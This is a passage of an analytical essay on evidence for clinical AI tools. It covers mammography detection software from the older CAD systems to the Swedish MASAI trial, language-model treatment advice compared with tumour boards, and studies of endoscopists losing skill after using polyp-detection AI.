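Researchers in the Netherlands helped build a tool much closer to what McDougall wanted. It gave men with prostate cancer personalised information about their treatment options and the likely side effects of each, which they and their doctors could then weigh. Prostate cancer suits such a tool because men with early disease can often choose between surgery, radiation and monitoring the tumour, and the first two can damage sexual function and bladder control to different degrees.

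The project was still discontinued. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, in *Discontent and Discontinuation*, interviewed 17 people involved in it, including clinicians, developers, employees of the decision-aid supplier, and a patient representative. Clinicians had to fit extra information into their consultations, which prompted them to rethink treatment decisions and how they organised care. It also caused tension over expertise and the limits of medical judgement. The project depended on an outside company, the regulations changed, and coordinating so many organisations took work and money.

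None of these problems shows that software can't take account of what patients want. The interviews covered how the people involved understood and used the tool, so they don't show whether men made choices they were happier with later. They do suggest that the reply about preferences as inputs overlooks the time required. A doctor can read a ranking like Watson's in seconds, while a tool that predicts side effects gives the doctor more to explain and the patient more to think about. This extra conversation is the tool's purpose, but a hospital has to find time for it in every consultation.

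### Language models and tumour boards

A patient can tell a language model her wishes in her own words, which Watson's fixed rankings did not allow. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared language models' treatment advice with that of specialists, nearly always a tumour board. They searched in February 2025, so the models are old, mostly ChatGPT versions from 2022 to 2024. More than half of the studies had 20 patients or fewer.

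The results varied widely, as Watson's had. For breast cancer, GPT-3.5 scored 16% in one study, 50% in another and 83% in a third. Part of the difference comes from how researchers scored agreement and worded their questions. Several teams got better results by refining the wording or including treatment guidelines. In one of the larger studies, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus agreed with the tumour board on 93% of 171 patients with prostate cancer. Dehdab and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 138 cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of muscle, fat and similar tissues. Experts rated its agreement with the tumour board as substantial, but it sometimes invented information and sometimes differed from the board on which chemotherapy to use or the order of treatments.

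Newer models would probably score higher, but the score would still measure concordance and have the same faults. Tumour boards also usually meet without the patient. If a model suggested milder chemotherapy because the patient had said she dreaded losing the feeling in her hands, and the board hadn't known this, researchers would count the disagreement against the model.

A better test would give a model the same case twice, changing only whether the patient wants as much time as possible or as little treatment as possible. If the recommendation stayed the same when the difference in survival was small, the model would not be taking her wishes into account. If it changed even when the milder treatment meant giving up a likely cure, the model might be giving her wishes too much weight, and a doctor would want to make sure she understood what she was turning down.

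## Computer-aided detection in mammography

Decisions in breast cancer screening are easier to judge than Watson's advice, which was hard to compare with a doctor's because nobody could see how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment. In screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If she has cancer, a biopsy usually confirms it, or a lump appears within a year or two. Companies have sold two generations of software to help with this decision. The first became common in American clinics before large studies found that it did little good, while the second has done well in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women.

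### How the older tools worked

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was supposed to catch cancers that a radiologist had overlooked. The software searched the image for tiny specks of calcium and dense patches that might be tumours, and marked each suspicious spot. The radiologist read the mammogram unaided, then decided whether any of the marks needed following up.

An early laboratory test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, helps explain both the enthusiasm and the later disappointment. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally seemed clear, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. The radiologists spotted the cancer in 32% of their readings without CAD and 42% with it. But the software marked 82% of the cancer-free cases, and the radiologists' false recalls rose from 17% to 24%.

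In that test, the radiologists made about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer they found with CAD. But a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with roughly five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If CAD changed accuracy by the same amount in ordinary screening, it would find about one extra cancer and cause about 140 extra false recalls for every 2,000 women screened.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, considered the most optimistic claim for CAD, that it raised sensitivity by 20%. Even if that were true, CAD would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have the tedious job of dismissing between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each useful one.

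### Why American clinics bought it

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets, but in 2001 radiologists still used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to Lehman and colleagues. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

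By 2015, Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers more than $20, a total of over $400 million a year. At the Medicare rate, a clinic that read 10,000 mammograms a year would collect $70,000, whether or not the CAD marks changed any decisions. Clinics no doubt also hoped to catch more cancers, but that alone doesn't explain why they adopted CAD, because they could have had the same hope in 2001, when hardly any of them used it.

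### What the large studies found

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date and described its results as surprising and disappointing.

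Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it.

| | Fenton's seven clinics, before CAD | The same clinics, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1998–2002 | 1998–2002 | 2003–2009 | 2003–2009 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
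| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

At the seven clinics, biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Fenton's team estimated that clinics would recall 157 women and biopsy 15 of them for each additional cancer found with CAD. The small rise in sensitivity may have been due to chance, since only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD. Fenton regretted that so many clinics had adopted CAD before anyone could be sure it helped, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

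Later studies addressed three objections that supporters of CAD could raise: that seven clinics were too few, that their radiologists were still learning to use it, and that clinics were replacing film with digital images. A larger study published in 2011 also found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Lehman and colleagues then used only digital mammograms, and excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to their results.

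The extra false alarms had disappeared by the time of the later study. Perhaps radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, which would have removed the harm along with any benefit. CAD helped radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct (1.2 cases per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without). But some of these cases would never become dangerous, and CAD did not increase the number of invasive cancers found.

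Lehman and colleagues also compared how 107 radiologists performed with and without CAD, because clinics with CAD might have employed weaker radiologists. These radiologists missed about 17 of every 100 cancers with the software (a sensitivity of 83.3%) and about 10 without it (89.6%). An earlier experiment suggests that automation bias is one reason. Radiologists in that experiment were less likely to act on a visible tumour when the software had failed to mark it. This bias is a particular problem for CAD, because the tool's only purpose is to catch what a radiologist overlooks.

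Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and the margin of error only just excludes the possibility of no difference. The typical radiologist in the group used CAD for 93% of readings, so there were relatively few unaided readings, and many of those came from other clinics with different patients. There is strong evidence that CAD didn't help, but only suggestive evidence that it made radiologists worse.

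### What happened to payment and use

CAD spread despite bad results. In 2012, five years after Fenton's study, 83% of screening mammograms in the network of clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied were digital images read with CAD. Fenton wrote a commentary to accompany the 2015 results, and The Hospitalist summed up its message in the headline *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

Since 2017, the standard US billing codes for mammography have included CAD, so Medicare pays the same whether or not a radiologist uses it. This ended the financial reason to buy the software but gave clinics that already owned it no reason to switch it off. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained about them. There was much less pressure to scale back CAD, since a radiologist can dismiss a false mark in a few seconds and for 15 years clinics were paid extra for using the software.

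CAD might have been more useful in Europe, where screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. This catches more cancers than a single reading but requires twice as many readings. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, though CAD led to slightly more recalls. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed the research and judged the evidence insufficient to settle the question. Still, CAD may have been an adequate substitute for a second radiologist even if it did not help a radiologist who would otherwise read alone.

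### How deep-learning readers differ

Engineers largely chose what older programs should look for, such as the shape and brightness of a spot. Newer programs learn what to look for from large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara, the product used in the Swedish trial, as a convolutional neural network. Such a network passes small filters over the image to detect simple patterns like edges, then combines these into larger patterns over many layers. During training, the computer keeps adjusting the filters to reduce the network's mistakes.

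Transpara marks suspicious spots, as CAD did, but also scores the whole examination for risk. A screening programme can use the score to decide how much attention each mammogram gets, which it could not do with marks alone.

Early results for AI were good, but so were CAD's. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's guidance, describes one system that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists, working alone and without the women's earlier mammograms. It also describes a review of 16 studies in which AI beat radiologists when both read test sets, but only matched them when compared with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening. The test sets may again have made software look better than it would be in practice, so a trial was needed.

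### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to screening by the usual two readers. It ran from April 2021 to December 2022 as part of the national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload.

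In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next.

| Score | Radiologists who read it | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | Score only |
| 8 or 9 | One | Score and marks on suspicious spots |
| 10 | Two | Score and marks on suspicious spots |
| 9.8 or above, within the 10s | Two | Score, marks and an extra-high-risk flag |

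Only 7.2% of the examinations scored 10, so nearly all the others needed just one reader. The software failed to score a few hundred, and these went to two readers as usual.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
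| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Their working hours may have fallen by less than 44%, since a radiologist may spend longer on a mammogram with a high score, but the reduction in readings is so large that they probably still saved time.

The advantage seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate among the first 80,033 women was 20% higher in the AI group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more as they saw which recalled women had cancer. Chance could also explain some of the change.

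### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Screening can find more cancers without helping anyone if the extra ones would never have caused trouble. This is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery and other treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one.

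Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard screening group. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would be no more than 20% more common with AI, and the 18% upper limit narrowly met that target.

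News reports often presented the 12% as an established benefit. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) even opens by saying that AI "reduced the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%", but doctors diagnosed more breast cancer in the AI group.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be chance, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures are easy to reconstruct. The interval rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which count as cancers that screening missed:

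338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would never have caused harm. If the 76 extra cancers in the AI group had all been harmless, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / 431, or 78.4%. So more than two thirds of the improvement could have appeared even if no woman had benefited.

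The extra cancers were probably not all harmless. Invasive cancers made up 53 of the 76, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to find. Doctors found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI group and six in the other group. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous. But the biggest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and some of these may have been growing very slowly.

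Screening and interval cancers together came to about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of women with cancer in each group. Apart from chance, the difference of 65 consists of cancers that nobody has yet found in the other group and cancers in the AI group that would otherwise never have come to light. Later screening rounds should help separate the two. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at the next round.

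### What the radiologists still decided

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and only radiologists could decide to recall or clear a woman. They could send a difficult case to a meeting where two of them made a joint decision. The software still had considerable influence because it determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

The radiologists were told to recall any woman with an extra-high-risk flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, or about 255 of 655. Recalling the other 400 would have increased recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final say to limit false alarms. That seems right, although the recall figures alone don't show how many of the 400 had a cancer that the radiologist wrongly dismissed.

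The software also influenced the radiologists, as the researchers intended. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, which was meant to make them less quick to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. They were told to turn on the software's marks only at the end of the reading, so that they searched the image themselves before seeing the marks. Hernström and colleagues call the effect of the scores a "beneficial bias", but it is beneficial only when the score is right. A wrongly low score could make a radiologist less careful with a cancer that no second reader will see, and a later section describes an experiment in which wrong AI labels misled even experienced radiologists. The MASAI results suggest that, under the trial's rules, correct scores helped more than wrong ones hurt.

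### The argument from evidence

CAD and Transpara are both software that looks for tumours in mammograms, but their trial results are very different. A radiologist in 2010 had good reason to pay little attention to CAD marks. A radiologist who ignored Transpara's scores today because CAD had been useless would probably miss cancers.

The argument is that clinicians should rely on a tool only as far as good studies of that tool, used in that way, show that patients do at least as well as before. Until such studies exist, clinicians should rely on their own judgement, since that is the standard the tool has to match. It would be unreasonable to keep distrusting the tool after a large trial had shown that patients do at least as well with it, because the distrust is based on a lack of evidence rather than on a belief about what computers can never do.

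A good result for one product or use also doesn't justify adopting a different one. Two other studies found only 4% to 5% more cancers with AI than with two radiologists and no AI. In the Swedish study of 55,581 women, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Two radiologists still read each mammogram in the Hungarian study, which included 15,953 women. Hernström and colleagues think the larger gain in MASAI may come from different software or from the way radiologists used it.

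How far AI can replace radiologists also depends on how it is used. In the Swedish study, AI with one radiologist did as well as two radiologists. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie in *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". However, replacing one of two readings is different from leaving a mammogram without any human reader. MASAI supports a system in which at least one radiologist reads every image. A hospital that let the software clear low-risk mammograms by itself would need evidence for that practice.

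The argument from evidence is a weaker defence of clinical judgement than those in the earlier cases, because it doesn't claim that radiologists have anything the software lacks. Hart's objection to the fluids depended on something he saw, and an oncologist may know that a patient dreads nausea. The argument from evidence no longer holds once the software wins a fair comparison. That is also its main attraction, because someone who makes it has to say in advance what would change her mind.

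Waiting for proof also means missing cancers in the meantime, if the tool works. MASAI's detection rates differ by 1.4 per 1,000, so a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waited. But American insurers didn't wait for proof before spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on CAD, which brought no measurable benefit. Some programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, while Norway, Australia and the UK are running trials, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. A programme that can't find enough radiologists has more reason to adopt AI before it is proven, since the alternative may be a longer wait for every woman.

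### Whether the result will carry over

MASAI's results may not apply to other hospitals, because the trial's conditions were fairly unusual. The four sites used mammography machines from a single manufacturer. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience of screening, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. The radiologists also recalled only about 2% of women, compared with around 9% in the American clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied.

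Most US clinics use one reader for each mammogram, so they have no second reading to eliminate and the 44% reduction in readings would not apply. The software might still help them find more cancers, but a second reading of the high-risk mammograms would add work.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54% of cancers and the first human reader found 44%. (Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up.) When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, on mammograms from new machines and patients, they found dataset shift and had to recalibrate its thresholds. The problem did no harm because the system was not yet influencing anyone's care. A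 hospital that had relied on the results from stored mammograms might have discovered the problem only after it affected patients.

Products also change faster than trials can test them. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which was already old when the trial's main result came out in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore mainly improved the scoring of cancers that radiologists were already finding. Version 2.1 is unlikely to be worse than the version in the trial, but it would not necessarily find more cancers.

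If every new version needed a trial of 100,000 women, no hospital could use a current product. A sensible compromise is to test updates on stored mammograms, run the software silently at each new site before it affects patients, and reserve new trials for new uses, such as clearing mammograms without a human reader. These checks provide much less evidence than a trial, but much more than most hospitals had when they started using CAD or their first sepsis alerts.

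Silent testing can't reveal long-term effects. The trial covered less than two years of screening, which was too short to measure deaths from breast cancer or whether radiologists lose some of their unaided skill. Radiologists who spend years reading mammograms that the software has scored low may also come to expect to find nothing and look less carefully.

A screening programme could watch for some of this by continuing to send a small random sample of mammograms to two radiologists without AI. If the software's advantage over them shrank, the programme would have to work out whether the cause was a change in the software, the patients or the readers. The radiologists would also get regular practice at reading without AI. If a programme did this for 5% of its mammograms, the extra readings would take only a small part of the time the software had saved.

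## AI in colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

The Swedish mammography trial was too short to show whether radiologists who work with AI get worse at reading images alone. Researchers have looked for a similar loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths before they become cancerous. In 2025, a Polish study reported that experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI than they had before their clinics started using it on some days. This is still almost the only direct evidence that AI weakens doctors' own skills, so the study's methods and other possible explanations for its result are important.

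### What the software adds

An endoscopist, the doctor who performs the colonoscopy, pushes the camera to the far end of the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly drawing the camera back. Polyp-detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a small growth on the lining. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Others, including most hyperplastic polyps, are harmless.

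The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the ADR is crude, because a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts the same as one that finds five large ones.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 8.1 percentage points. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that this benefit comes particularly from very small polyps, and that endoscopists using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which mostly did not benefit patients.

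Results from everyday practice vary. A pooled analysis of non-randomised studies found no improvement in detection. But *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that randomised whole US veterans' hospital facilities instead of individual patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that used the software and fell slightly at the others.

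### Why two guideline panels held back

Two panels reviewed the evidence in early 2025, and neither supported routine use. The BMJ Rapid Recommendation, by Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, weakly recommended against it, meaning the panel thought most well-informed patients would decline the software but some could reasonably want it. The AGA's guideline, by Sultan, Shung and colleagues, made no recommendation.

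Both panels accepted that AI finds more adenomas but doubted that finding them helps patients enough. The trials had not followed people long enough to count cancers, so the panels relied on a simulation. It estimated that over ten years, for every 10,000 people, AI would prevent 11 bowel cancers and two deaths, and would put 635 more people on more frequent colonoscopies. That is about 58 people with extra procedures for each cancer prevented. The AGA panel had very low certainty in the simulation's estimates. Deskilling can't have been a major reason for either decision, because both panels published before the Polish study.

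A conference abstract has since reported fewer cancers with AI. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors diagnosed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in 0.11% of patients in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. The abstract compared different years, so other improvements in care may explain the difference. It also reported a detection rate below 0.2% for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal kind, while the Polish endoscopists found about six per 100 colonoscopies. Its database probably missed most advanced adenomas, so its other figures are hard to trust. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large studies such as ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, as the way to settle whether better detection prevents cancer.

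### The Polish study

Four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial introduced the AI software in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, for ordinary diagnostic patients as well as trial participants. Budzyń and colleagues used the diagnostic patients' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while staff were getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

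Before they began using the AI software, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed with the software off (145 of 648).

| Centre | ADR before AI arrived | ADR afterwards, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
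| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The confidence interval for the overall 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, which suggests the endoscopists were mostly missing smaller growths. However, there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the falls were uneven, but not why the rate fell at all four centres, since the researchers hadn't picked them for their high rates.

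Five of the endoscopists were women, and their combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure after AI would have been about 26%, so these five people accounted for two thirds of the fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. Perhaps they happened to work at the centres with the highest rates.

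### What else changed in those months

A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything that changed between the two periods. On January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study's second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI.

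Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work, rather than the software, might be responsible. Hurried endoscopists inspect the bowel less carefully. But the diagnostic colonoscopies were replacing screening ones, which the study didn't count, so the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than the study's count of colonoscopies. The researchers also had no records of how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to show whether they were rushing.

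The waiting list may also have changed which patients had colonoscopies. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. However, they could adjust only for recorded information, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

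On days when AI was on, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 25.3%, better than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but no better than the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI was partly making up for a loss it had caused. They add that the randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit for the same reason, if endoscopists in those trials were already relying on it when they examined the comparison group.

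The figures would fit equally well if something unrelated to AI, such as the different patients, had lowered everyone's rate by 6 points and the software had then raised it by 3. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need centres that never had the software, where an unrelated cause would still lower the rate. The veterans' study had such centres, and over time they did slightly worse than the centres with AI, so the benefit in the trials is probably at least partly real.

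Three months is a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the endoscopists' abilities were unlikely to have drifted for some other reason, but it is an equally good argument against AI having eroded them. A lapse of attention is more plausible. Endoscopists used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively without it, and the researchers cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less with AI on. They told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior," which may be a better description than deskilling, because behaviour can change back quickly.

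### Two studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found that the Polish study was the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a loss of skill and did not find one.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Instead of the ADR, the researchers used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.)

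| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after its removal than before its arrival.

This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. That group also got no benefit from the software, so they had little reason to start relying on it. The measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI helps most with and which people may stop looking for.

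The timing also differed. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians stopped using it entirely before the final measurement. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once the tool is removed, which fits a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

A larger study fits less well with the idea that switching between AI-assisted and unaided work makes endoscopists careless. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises three years of work by 53 endoscopists, who performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. On their unaided colonoscopies, those who started with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) kept improving, and those who started with a low one stayed about the same. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists naturally improve over three years, which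 could hide a modest loss of skill.

There is little evidence that AI has made experienced endoscopists permanently worse. It may well make some of them less attentive when it is off. A trial comparing centres with and without AI could test that properly.

### The argument from skill

People cite the Polish study so often because it seems to support a general argument for protecting clinical judgement:

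1. Every tool makes mistakes, so patients need a clinician who can notice them.
2. To notice a mistake, the clinician has to be able to do at least part of the task unaided.
3. People who rely on a tool get less practice at the task, and their ability declines.
4. So the more a hospital relies on a tool, the less protection its clinicians provide against the tool's mistakes.

The argument from loss of skill can apply even if the clinician knows nothing the software lacks, unlike the argument from missing information. Showing that the software is accurate today doesn't settle it, since people come to rely on accurate tools.

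Losing unaided skill weakens an endoscopist's ability to catch the software's misses more than its false alarms. Even if her own searching has become lazy, she can still recognise a bubble that the software has marked as a polyp. But she will find a polyp the software misses only if she is still searching for herself. A hospital worried about deskilling should therefore look mainly at what its staff miss, because how often they reject false alarms is a poor measure of lost skill.

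Many clinicians share the worry. The most quoted figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), which found that 74% of clinicians were concerned about deskilling (77% of doctors and 70% of nurses). Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026) reports that Ipsos polled 355 clinicians and 254 patients in March. The question in the report's chart is "How concerned are you about deskilling?", but the report's text says the 74% expect deskilling to be among the greatest risks of relying on AI. Healthcare Dive repeated this stronger claim, but clinicians can be concerned about deskilling without considering it one of the greatest risks. Healthcare Dive also notes that Wolters Kluwer sells an AI product, though this gives the company no obvious reason to exaggerate this fear.

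Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of doctors, 88% had some concern about skill loss and 70% worried about students and trainee doctors, but only 28% worried about themselves. Their own skills may be safer, but Budzyń and colleagues had also assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected, and the endoscopists in their study were about as experienced as doctors get.

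### When a lost skill doesn't matter

Doctors have lost skills before without harming patients. Few can now diagnose a heart problem with a stethoscope as well as their predecessors could, but patients are better off because of ultrasound. If a tool is always available and works better, it's hard to see why anyone should pay to preserve the skill it replaces.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Cleveland, gives a similar example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He once worried about how younger surgeons who had trained on keyhole and robotic operations would deal with complications, because "they don't know how to open the abdomen." Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

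His example supports the reply, but only in the long run. In the years before the technology caught up, a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. Chehade says medicine had to work towards the solution. Hospitals that adopt AI now are in a similar period, and they can't know how long it will last.

Whether polyp-detection software is good for patients overall depends on how often it is on. Suppose it raises the ADR by *g* points when it is on, and reliance lowers the ADR by *l* points when it is off, both compared with the rate before anyone used it. If *a* is the share of colonoscopies with the software on, endoscopists find adenomas in more patients overall when

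*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *l*.

With the 8-point gain from the pooled trials and the 6-point loss from Poland, *a* has to be above 43%. A clinic with the software in every room would easily exceed that. But in the Polish figures, the ADR was lower than before even with the software on. If those figures are right and AI caused the whole fall, *g* is negative and no value of *a* would give a net gain.

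The best evidence on which view is closer to the truth comes from the veterans' hospitals. Their 4-point gain in detection was for whole facilities, presumably including colonoscopies done without the software, so any loss of unaided skill should already have reduced it. For finding adenomas, at least, the reply looks stronger than the argument from skill.

Endoscopists' skill still matters because the software can't perform a colonoscopy. It marks only what the camera shows, and the endoscopist has to steer the camera behind folds and wash the lining clean. The software therefore depends on the skill it might weaken, unlike keyhole surgery, which eventually replaced much of the older surgical skill. The software also isn't suited to all patients. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the cases used to train it may not have included the abnormal tissue of people with inflammatory bowel disease,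 who made up 13% of the patients in their study.

A lost skill also matters more when the work can't wait. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies if its software breaks down, but an emergency department still has to find the patients with sepsis that night if its sepsis alert fails. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told Newsweek that part of the job is to work out "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Recognising sepsis is among the most important of those skills, and spotting a two-millimetre polyp unaided probably isn't.

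### Skills that trainees never learn

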